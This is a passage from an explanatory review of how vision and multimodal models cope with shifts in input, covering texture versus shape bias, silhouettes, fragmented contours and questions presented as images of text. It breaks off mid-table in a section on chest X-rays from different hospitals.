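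The researchers then looked at the layers before the final features and found that the model processed quick drawings differently from other images, using fewer of the same neurons. They suggest that it had learned a partly separate way of recognising quick drawings, which worked only for the objects it had been trained on. This may also partly explain why feature-matching methods often disappoint, since similar final features can come from quite different processing.

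These were small models trained on little data, and variety of styles mattered less with a larger training set. When the researchers trained mainly on about ten million web images, adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches only from 48.3% to 51.2%. They attribute the small gain partly to the sketches and clipart already among the web images.

### How to read the scores of 2025

Recent models score well on the tests that ResNet-50 failed. Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, learns from images without captions. With a final layer trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it scored about 91% on ImageNet-R and 71% on ImageNet-Sketch. Perception Encoder, tested the same way, scored about 92% and 72%.

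Web-scale training largely solves the problem for someone who needs software that recognises drawings, because users do not care whether a model worked out what a cartoon dog looks like from photographs or learned it from a million cartoons. Broad training data also seem to do little harm to accuracy on natural images, since the CLIP model trained with 16 million renditions was nearly as good on them as the one trained without. In effect, web-scale training extends Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's advice to collect some cartoons, because it covers thousands of styles at once.

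The scores are much weaker evidence that models can now handle styles they have not seen. Both models learned from huge collections of web images that almost certainly include many drawings, so ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are probably no longer out-of-distribution for them. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from the training data, CLIP lost most of its advantage. They conclude that domain generalisation remains unsolved even for models trained on very large datasets.

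That conclusion is well supported for CLIP models of the size they trained, but it does not show that large models can handle only familiar styles. The best models did fairly well on LAION-C's invented distortions, which are probably rare on the web, and variety in the training data helped Kempf and colleagues' models with sketches they had never seen. Models will most likely have partial success with a new style, depending on how much it resembles the styles in their training data. They could still fail almost completely on a style as unusual as quick drawings were for Kempf and colleagues' models.

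Testing this properly for a model like DINOv3 would require removing the renditions from its training data and retraining it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had done this even with tens of millions of images, and doing it with billions would take far more computation.

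## Whether models rely on texture, local edges or whole shape

A cartoon cat has roughly the outline of a real cat but no fur. A network that recognises cats mainly by their fur should therefore fail on the cartoon, however clear the drawing is. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks work this way, using pictures in which the shape came from one kind of object and the surface from another. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.)

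### A cat with elephant skin

The researchers first tested people and four networks trained on ImageNet on ordinary photographs, and both recognised nearly all of them. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the same objects, and the gap was even larger on pictures reduced to edges. These results did not prove that the networks needed texture, because they had trained only on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

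The main experiment therefore used pictures with natural-looking surfaces. The researchers used style transfer to combine photographs of objects on white backgrounds with close-ups of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. This technique gradually adjusts an image until its features in a neural network match the layout of one picture and the surface patterns of another. It produced 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, including one of a cat with elephant skin.

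Ten people saw each picture briefly and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions were to choose the object they saw, with no right or wrong answer. The table leaves out the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
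| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Reliance on texture would explain why cartoons cause more errors than small changes of angle. If a cat turns by ten degrees, its outline changes a little, but most of the visible fur looks the same. A cartoon of the cat keeps much of the outline but replaces the fur with flat colour. Reliance on texture is a weaker explanation for errors on strongly rotated objects, since a bus on its side still has its paint and windows.

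### Training on restyled pictures

To find out whether the preference came from the networks' design or their training, Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which each photograph took on the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so that surface patterns no longer indicated what the object was. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Both networks had the same design, so the original preference must have come largely from the training images.

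The table shows how often the right class was among each network's five best guesses.

| Trained on | Tested on photographs | Tested on restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Restyled pictures | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The researchers started training the second network from one already trained on photographs, so photographs were not a new domain for it. That earlier training may partly explain why the second network seems to handle a change of style far better than the first.

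### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise several objections to this experiment. The texture pictures contain pieces of shape, most obviously when the "texture" is a mass of bottles. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape fills only part of it. The icons that people clicked on showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

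*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly supports the objection about the background. When the pictures had no texture in the background, the 86 models tested chose the shape much more often, and training on restyled pictures produced an increase of about the same size. The measured preference therefore depends heavily on how much of the picture the texture covers.

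Burgert and colleagues also argue that a network's preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much it needs either one. Suppose a network gives 3 points to the animal that matches the texture and 2 to the animal that matches the outline, then picks the animal with the most points. If a picture of a cat loses its fur texture, "cat" still gets 2 points and wins. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2. This network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, but makes no errors when only texture is missing.

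### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks rely on each cue by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall arrangement, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.

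Twenty people and a range of models classified the pictures. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that remained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
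| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing texture reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 with basic training by about a fifth, while disrupting local shape reduced it by nearly three quarters. Modern training, which distorts the training images in more varied ways, more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept when local shape was disrupted. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, did slightly better, and CLIP came close to human results on every measure. Some other convolutional networks with modern training, such as EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

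The comparison between texture and shape is uneven, however. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A cue will seem less important if only half of it is removed. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet, which could confuse a network in other ways. The experiment is good evidence that these networks need local shape, but much weaker evidence that they need little texture.

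The results also differed between kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape did the most harm. The medical models generally depended more on colour, although the effect varied between datasets and one of them contained only greyscale X-rays. The aerial and satellite models depended most on texture, which makes sense because a field or a residential area has a characteristic surface pattern but no typical outline.

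Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. The experiments with ResNet-50 are evidence against the strong form of this claim, because changing how the network was trained greatly changed both its preference for texture and its dependence on local shape. But a network that stops relying on texture does not necessarily rely on whole shapes.

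### Parts and their arrangement

Local shape includes the curve of an ear or the corner of a window, while whole shape is the way such parts fit together. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested how people and neural networks use each. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the contour locally, for instance by making it jagged, people still recognized the objects easily, but the networks could no longer classify them accurately.

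Doshi and colleagues made a stricter test from visual anagrams, pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator produced each pair by gradually refining a noisy picture. At each step, it computed one correction to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, then combined the two.

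The test has 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal, and a model scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. A model that responded only to the pieces would give the same answer for both pictures and never score a point. Random guessing would get one pair in 81 right, on average.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7% on the anagrams, while the best models came close to the human score. ImageNet accuracy did not predict these scores well. Two models that were about 75 to 76% accurate on ImageNet scored 23.6% and 77.8% on the anagrams. Both are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from any of them, but the better one, SigLIP, had learned from captioned web images.

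Doshi and colleagues tested whether a model could solve the anagrams by looking only at the joins between pieces. They used BagNets, convolutional networks that see only small patches of the image, at most 33 pixels wide. These scored no more than 5.5%, so the joins alone do not seem to give enough information. The researchers also altered DINOv2, another strong model. Its score dropped sharply when they prevented its middle layers from combining distant patches, but hardly changed when they blocked only the connections between neighbouring patches.

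Training on restyled pictures made networks choose shape more often in the cue-conflict test but barely improved their anagram scores. The networks apparently learned to ignore texture without getting much better at recognising how the parts fit together.

The anagrams look like paintings, so the models trained on web images may have scored higher partly because their training data included that style. The training sets also differed in size, so the comparison does not show which aspect of training matters.

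### Broken outlines

People can recognise a pan from a few disconnected pieces of its outline by joining them into a continuous contour, which is called contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this ability with 50 people and 1,038 networks.

The researchers replaced the outlines of 48 everyday objects with dots or short line segments, and varied the number of fragments from 12% to 100% of the maximum. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8% of the time. The researchers tested many of the networks unchanged, and also gave each network a new final layer trained on 120 other fragmented pictures. The table shows approximate accuracies for people and already-trained networks, calculated from the researchers' fitted curves.

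| Fragments shown | People | Networks as they were | Networks with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Extra fragments helped people much more than they helped the networks. Training on fragmented pictures clearly improved the networks but left them far behind people on the fuller outlines. Most networks had no trouble with complete outlines, so the gaps caused the difficulty, not just the lack of colour and texture.

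Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-4o performed nearly as well as people without any training on the task. Among the networks with a new final layer, accuracy rose with the number of training images (a correlation of 0.81), and those trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Network design mattered much less. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same experiment, states that all the networks performed far below people on fragmented images, but GPT-4o's result in the full paper shows that this claim is too strong.

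Both people and networks did better with line segments than with dots. A line segment shows which way the outline runs, so this suggests that networks join fragments somewhat as people do, though usually less well.

### Shape with and without shading

A silhouette leaves out the shading that makes a mug look round. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested how much that shading matters. They rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, such as elephants and mugs, from 12 directions each. They covered every view with each of 100 textures from objects in the same categories. This gave 120,000 pictures with shading, plus a second version of each in which only the outline showed the shape.

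The researchers asked 125 students to name the shape in one set of trials and the texture in another. Five networks classified the same kinds of pictures without instructions.

| | Shape correct, outline only | Shape correct, with shading |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 92% |
| Networks, average | 35% | 46% |

The networks' answers matched the texture 27% of the time without shading and 19% with it. Even if all of those answers had counted as correct, the networks would have scored well below people. But when a standard ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 56% of the time even without shading, compared with 22% in the 2018 experiment. The pictures in the newer test had a plain black background, which fits the objection that the earlier test showed too much texture.

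The students also found shape easier to identify than texture when the researchers asked them about texture. In the pictures without shading, they named only 56% of the textures correctly and took longer than they did with shapes. They answered by pressing keys, so the outline icons in the 2018 experiment were probably not the main reason people favoured shape.

Cutler and colleagues also compared familiar viewpoints, such as an elephant from the side, with unfamiliar ones, such as an elephant from behind. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for unfamiliar viewpoints but left it at 95% for familiar ones. It raised the networks' accuracy by 12 points for familiar viewpoints and 8 points for unfamiliar ones. The researchers conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. That may be right, but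 people were already so accurate from familiar viewpoints that shading could hardly have helped.

The researchers also retrained only the final layer of a vision transformer on the shaded pictures. Its accuracy on shape rose from 62% to 97.7%. The earlier layers must therefore have contained information about shape that the original final layer gave too little weight. However, the same 100 objects appeared in training and testing, so the network may have learned to recognise those particular objects rather than elephants or mugs in general.

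Other kinds of training can make models better at perceiving three-dimensional shape. In the conference talk *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views and information about the camera's movement matched people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape.

### Conflicting results on silhouettes

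Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models can recognise silhouettes as well as people do. In one, published in *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report from Südostschweiz, describes how the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others were filled with many small copies of the object, which kept its details but destroyed the large outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes.

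*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used 80 silhouettes from the 2018 study to compare 45 models with the ten people who originally classified them. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than those people. The table shows some of the results, including error consistency (κ), the measure of shared errors used earlier for distorted images.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
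|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |

With only 80 pictures, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about eight or nine points either way, so many of the individual models' leads over people could be due to chance. The people also saw each silhouette only briefly. The silhouettes have been public for years, so some of the commercial models may have trained on them.

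ResNet-50's score is especially surprising because it had done much worse than people on silhouettes in 2018. The difference is probably because Athreya and Malladi replaced the network's original classifier. They averaged its features for the other 80 silhouettes in the collection to get a typical example of each category, then matched each test silhouette to the closest one. As in Cutler and colleagues' experiment, the network's features contained more information about shape than its usual answers reflected.

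The commercial models had no such examples and still did well, so current models now seem able to recognise silhouettes. The New York study used different pictures and three times as many categories, which may have made its test harder. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the New York results as evidence of a structural problem that more data or larger models will not solve. That claim is hard to reconcile with the contour experiment, where networks trained on more images did much better.

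Models can also be about as accurate as people but find different silhouettes difficult. Only four of the 45 models, all of them commercial, made errors that matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly the same accuracy, but Opus 4.6's errors were much more like people's.

### Why training favours easy local cues

Local cues are often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A BagNet that used only patches of nine by nine pixels, with no information about how they were arranged, had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs. On restyled pictures, the same kind of network reached only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a full ResNet-50.

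Local cues are also easier to learn. A photograph of a cat may contain hundreds of small patches of fur that look much alike whether the cat is sitting or running, but it contains only one outline, which changes with every pose. A network therefore needs many pictures to learn the range of possible outlines, and has to combine distant parts of each one. Fine detail also helps a network classify ImageNet images, because many of the classes are dog breeds with similar shapes.

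Once a network has learned an easy cue, it gets a weaker training signal for learning a harder one. In standard training, the loss for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Training pushes up the score of that class in proportion to 1 − p. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for a picture of a cat, the push is 0.5. If fur has already raised the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, a tenth as strong, so any weights that might detect the outline receive a weaker signal.

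Pictures in which an animal's fur is hidden or misleading still produce large errors, so the network can learn something about shape from them. This may be one reason larger and more varied datasets help, as they contain more pictures that the network cannot classify from local cues. Restyling every training picture has a similar effect because it makes texture useless as a cue.

### From cue use to accuracy after a shift

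A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so a texture-based answer in the cue-conflict test is not really an error. How a preference for texture affects accuracy after a domain shift depends on whether the shift changes the texture and whether the model can use the remaining cues. Texture may be the right cue for a model that works on satellite images, and training that model to prefer shape could make it perform worse.

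Missing texture probably explains only part of the accuracy that models lose on cartoons. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture in images, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy. On the cartoons, paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 kept only about 40% of its accuracy. The two tests differ in many ways, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. But cartoonists also simplify ears, paws and other small contours, which should cause trouble for a network that depends on local shape, even if it can recognize animals without the texture of their fur.

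Training on restyled pictures improved accuracy after some shifts. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on both ordinary and restyled pictures, its error score on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 69.3, although it had not trained on any of the corruptions in that benchmark. But training only on restyled pictures made a network more sensitive to blur and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%.

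Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater use of shape, but restyling also exposes a network to thousands of new colours and surface patterns, and this variety alone could help. Burgert and colleagues cite research in which restyling improved robustness independently of shape bias, and other work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well models generalised.

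Whole-shape perception predicts robustness better than a preference for shape over texture does. Across Doshi and colleagues' 86 models, accuracy on noisy images correlated at 0.81 with the anagram score and at 0.62 with the preference for shape. This does not prove that perceiving whole shapes makes a model robust, because training on more varied images could improve both. Training on restyled images made networks more robust to corruptions but hardly improved their anagram scores, which suggests that robustness can also increase without much improvement in whole-shape perception.

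## The same question given as text and as a picture of text

Some multimodal language models solve far fewer maths problems from a photograph of the page than from typed text, even when they can copy out nearly every word in the photograph correctly.

### How the two inputs differ

A language model splits typed text into tokens and looks up each token's list of numbers in a table. Typed text has no font, size or colour, so the same token always gets the same list.

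Unlike typed text, a picture of text goes through a vision encoder, which turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers, as in the robot model π0.5. Another step then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. A patch may contain half a letter or parts of two lines, and a new font changes every patch that contains text. The same words therefore reach the language model as different numbers, and the model can learn to treat them alike only through training.

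Replacing a typed question with a picture of it changes the modality, the form in which information arrives. This fits the definition of covariate shift only loosely, because the correct answer stays the same but the two kinds of input do not overlap at all. The picture is also not necessarily out-of-distribution, because developers train these models on both text and images, including many images of documents. However, the training data may include few pictures of maths problems paired with long worked solutions.

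### Seven models and five kinds of input

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on seven benchmarks. For five of them, it turned typed questions into black text on a white image. The questions covered general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC and GPQA), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The other two used images of real pages from scientific papers (QASPER) and Wikipedia (SQuAD).

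The researchers presented the questions in five ways:

- Typed: the question and instructions are both text.
- Image: the question and instructions are both in the image.
- Mixed: the question is in the image and the instructions are typed.
- One step: the model transcribes the image and solves the problem in a single response.
- Two steps: the model transcribes the image, then answers from its own transcript without the image.

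The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Typed | Image | Mixed | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
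| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 75.9% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 percentage points lower when the problem was given as an image instead of text. It regained all of those points when it transcribed the image first, so it could read the problems. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B scored no lower on images. But transcribing first lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 28 points, so it isn't a safe fix for every model.

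The strangest result came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which did almost equally well with typed problems and with images, but nearly always failed when the problem was in the image and the instructions were typed. Poor reading cannot explain these failures, because both image versions contained the same problem.

The loss was usually much smaller outside arithmetic. On MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 78.4% to 71.0% and GPT-5.2 from 92.3% to 90.9%.

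### Answers without working

Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per arithmetic problem when the problem was typed and 32 when it was an image. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average four miles per hour, after covering the first six miles in two hours. Given the typed version, the model worked out that she had one hour left for the last six miles and correctly answered 6. Given the image, it wrote only an incorrect final answer, 12.

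Sun and colleagues conclude that models are less likely to reason through a question when it is presented as an image. When they added "Please think step-by-step" to the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 87.0%, and Pixtral's from 8.1% to 73.2%.

Pixtral's results suggest that the wording of the instructions also mattered. It scored only 3.8% on typed problems, so the image format can hardly have stopped it from working them out. The instructions were to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags. This allowed working outside the tags, but a model could easily interpret it as a request for the answer alone. The experiment may therefore partly measure how each model interprets an ambiguous instruction in each format.

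Shorter answers also don't explain InternVL3-8B's loss. Its accuracy fell from 78.0% on typed problems to 42.5% on images, even though it wrote slightly more for images (142 words against 131). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not fully establish the cause.

### Fonts and real pages

Changing the font or colours of the rendered text altered accuracy by up to 38 points, and imitation handwriting lowered it the most. When two of the models were asked to transcribe 300 images of this handwriting, they got only 0.9 to 6.1% of the words wrong, and these errors did not predict which questions they answered incorrectly. An unfamiliar style may therefore lower accuracy even when a model can read it, though a single misread digit can lead to a wrong answer in arithmetic.

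Models sometimes did better with images than with text. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested scored higher with images of the pages, and GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to the many documents in the models' training data. This explanation fits InternVL3-8B well, which scored 44.0% with typed text, 44.6% with a plain rendering of that text and 54.4% with images of the real pages. But GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% with the plain rendering, so the familiar look of the pages explains little of its gain.

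Most models did worse with Wikipedia screenshots than with typed passages, but the text in the screenshots sometimes differed from the original passages. When models received the original passages as images and the instructions as typed text, their accuracy averaged 5.1 points higher than with typed text alone.

### A larger set of models

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, presenting each question once as text and once as a picture of that text. Some questions were about a photograph or diagram, which the model received separately in both versions. Across 18 representative models, presenting the question as a picture lowered accuracy by an average of 10.5 points for questions with a photograph or diagram and 15.2 points for those without one.

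Liu and colleagues suggest that the other image helps the model work out what the question means. That is plausible, but the two groups also contain different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points overall, while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. On the questions without another image, which come from MMLU, GPT-5.2 lost 13 points, compared with 1.4 on MMLU in Sun and colleagues' test. The gap for a given model therefore depends heavily on how researchers select and present the questions.

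Liu and colleagues mainly blame poor visual recognition for the lower scores on pictures of text. Small print and imitation handwriting widened the gap between typed questions and images, and text-recognition software narrowed it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with typed questions, 52.3% with images and 56.0% when a separate program transcribed the images first. Transcription recovered more than half of the loss, but this does not prove that Qwen3-VL-8B had misread the images, because with a transcript the model also no longer had to reason directly from an image.

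### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced individual words in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name. In a question about playing cards, for example, a picture of cards might replace the word "cards". The study used 6,946 computer-generated pictures, about 4.6 per question.

All 42 models were less accurate with pictures of text than with text. The drop averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. In a closer analysis of nine models, replacing one item lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 points, and replacing more lowered it by around 20.

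Adding blank white images to the typed questions changed accuracy by no more than one point, so longer inputs did not cause the loss. The researchers also replaced the same words with pictures of those words. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% with typed words, 97.6% with pictures of the words and 92.6% with pictures of the objects. For seven of the nine models, at least 72% of the loss appeared only with pictures of objects. TokenSwap therefore mostly measures how well models work out what a picture stands for, rather than how well they read.

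Some of the pictures may not have conveyed the intended word. Two people who were shown a sample of 213 pictures chose the right meaning from four options for 92% and 89% of them. If one picture in ten were unclear and the unclear ones were spread evenly across the questions, nearly four in ten questions would contain at least one. But the researchers kept only questions that another model could still answer after replacing the pictures with its own captions, which should have removed many of the questions with the least clear pictures.

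Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. But asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the loss, perhaps because longer reasoning does not help much if a model has misunderstood a picture.

### Separating reading from reasoning

Misreading, skipped working and unfamiliar rendering can all lower accuracy on images. To separate misreading from the rest, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, compared answers from typed text, from the image and from the model's own transcript of the image. The total loss then has two parts:

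typed − image = (typed − transcript) + (transcript − image)

The accuracy lost when a question is shown as an image can be split into the loss from transcription errors and the loss that remains even though the model can transcribe the question. On 500 maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% with typed text, 76.4% with its own transcript and 70.9% with the image. Transcription errors therefore explain none of the loss, since the model scored about 0.9 points higher with its transcript than with the typed text. The remaining loss is the 5.5-point gap between the transcript and the image. The other three models in the main test showed a similar pattern.

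Lau and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in every case, and the solutions were about as long for images as for typed problems. Skipped steps therefore can't explain this smaller loss, though they can explain Qwen3-VL-8B's collapse on GSM8K. The loss also persisted when the text was white on black and when the images were square, so it did not depend on one particular rendering.

When Qwen3-VL-8B answered an image incorrectly, it had transcribed the problem correctly 92% of the time. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and would have got many of the same problems wrong as typed text too.

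A model might also read more carefully when asked to transcribe than when asked to answer. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) looked for signs of this using factual questions and images of the passages that answer them. With letters about 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B included the correct answer in its transcript for 84% of the questions. On those questions, it scored 66.4% from a transcript and 55.7% from the image. Most of its wrong answers were other names or terms from the same passage, not misspellings. The correct words were also as easy to detect inside the model when it answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly.

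Shi found a possible cause in the order in which the model processes information. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, and the answer draws on the image mainly between layers 14 and 30. But the letters only start to become recognisable as words at layer 24. Shi estimates that 81% of the information taken from the image reaches the answer before the letters have become words. Typed text avoids this problem because it enters the first layer as words.

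Increasing the height of already legible letters from 15 to 24 pixels reduced the gap between transcript and image from 10.7 points to 3.8. Across Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones transcribed more of the answers, but the gap stayed between 11 and 14 points.

Shi disputes Sun and colleagues' explanation. In this test, models that reason before answering had little or no gap between text and pictures of text, but their reasoning usually quoted the passage. When Shi prevented them from reasoning and gave them a transcript written without knowledge of the question, they kept about two thirds of the benefit. Transcribing the text seems to have mattered more than reasoning about it.

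The two explanations may apply to different tasks. The answers to Shi's questions are stated in a passage, while a GSM8K problem requires several calculations, so a model that skips them will often fail even if it reads the problem correctly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) supports Shi's more general point. When a passage conflicted with what models had learned in training, they used the passage differently when it was an image than when it was typed, although they could transcribe the image almost perfectly.

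### Training models to use the image

Sun and colleagues closed most of the gap with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. They had each model solve typed problems, kept the correct solutions, and trained the model to write the same solutions when given images of the problems. This took about 7,000 examples and two hours on one GPU. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and its accuracy on typed problems stayed about the same.

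The researchers left the vision encoder unchanged, so it must already have extracted enough information to solve the problems. The benefit sometimes carried over to other subjects. For example, training InternVL3-8B on arithmetic raised its accuracy on MMLU images from 33.9% to 68.0%.

The gap can shrink because a model gets worse at typed questions. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU reduced its gap there from 7.4 points to 0.5, mainly by lowering its accuracy on typed questions from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its accuracy on images rose by less than one point.

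Lau and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems that a model could solve as text but not as images. Training on the images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of maths problems from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on the same problems as text raised it to 79.3%, so most of the gain from training on images probably came from extra maths training. The advantage of training on images was larger for problems with diagrams, where it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 65.8%, compared with 57.5% after training on text.

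Hua and colleagues reduced the TokenSwap gap by training on text in which pictures replaced some of the words. After this training, Qwen2-VL-7B lost 16.7 points with the pictures, compared with 26.8 after training on the same text without them.

### Models from late 2026

Lau and colleagues also tested three newer models on the maths problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

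| Model | Maths, typed | Maths, image | Science, typed | Science, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

The models lost little on the maths problems, but they solve nearly all of them, so a difference would be hard to detect. On the harder science questions, they lost between 4 and 10 points. This comparison does not include the models' own transcripts, so misreading could account for some of the loss.

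In October 2026, Shi tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 on 90 of the factual questions. GPT-6.1 scored 3.6 points lower with the image than with its own transcript, and Gemini 4 scored no lower. With so few questions, GPT-6.1's drop could be due to chance, and Gemini 4 could still do slightly worse with images.

Gemini 4 still had trouble with very small print. On 600 questions about long documents shrunk into compact images, it scored 75.7% from the images alone and 82.3% when it was also given passages transcribed by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. Qwen3-VL-8B had enlarged the relevant pages before transcribing them, so Gemini 4's difficulty may have been in reading the tiny letters rather than in using what it had read.

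## Models moved to a new hospital or a new camera site

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the shift themselves, for example by turning an object over or adding noise to its picture. The shift arises on its own when a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere or an ecologist puts a camera in a new valley. The images there usually look different, and the diseases or animals may also be more or less common than in the training data. These two changes are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

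### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and tested them on X-rays of new patients from all three sources.

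The table shows the AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
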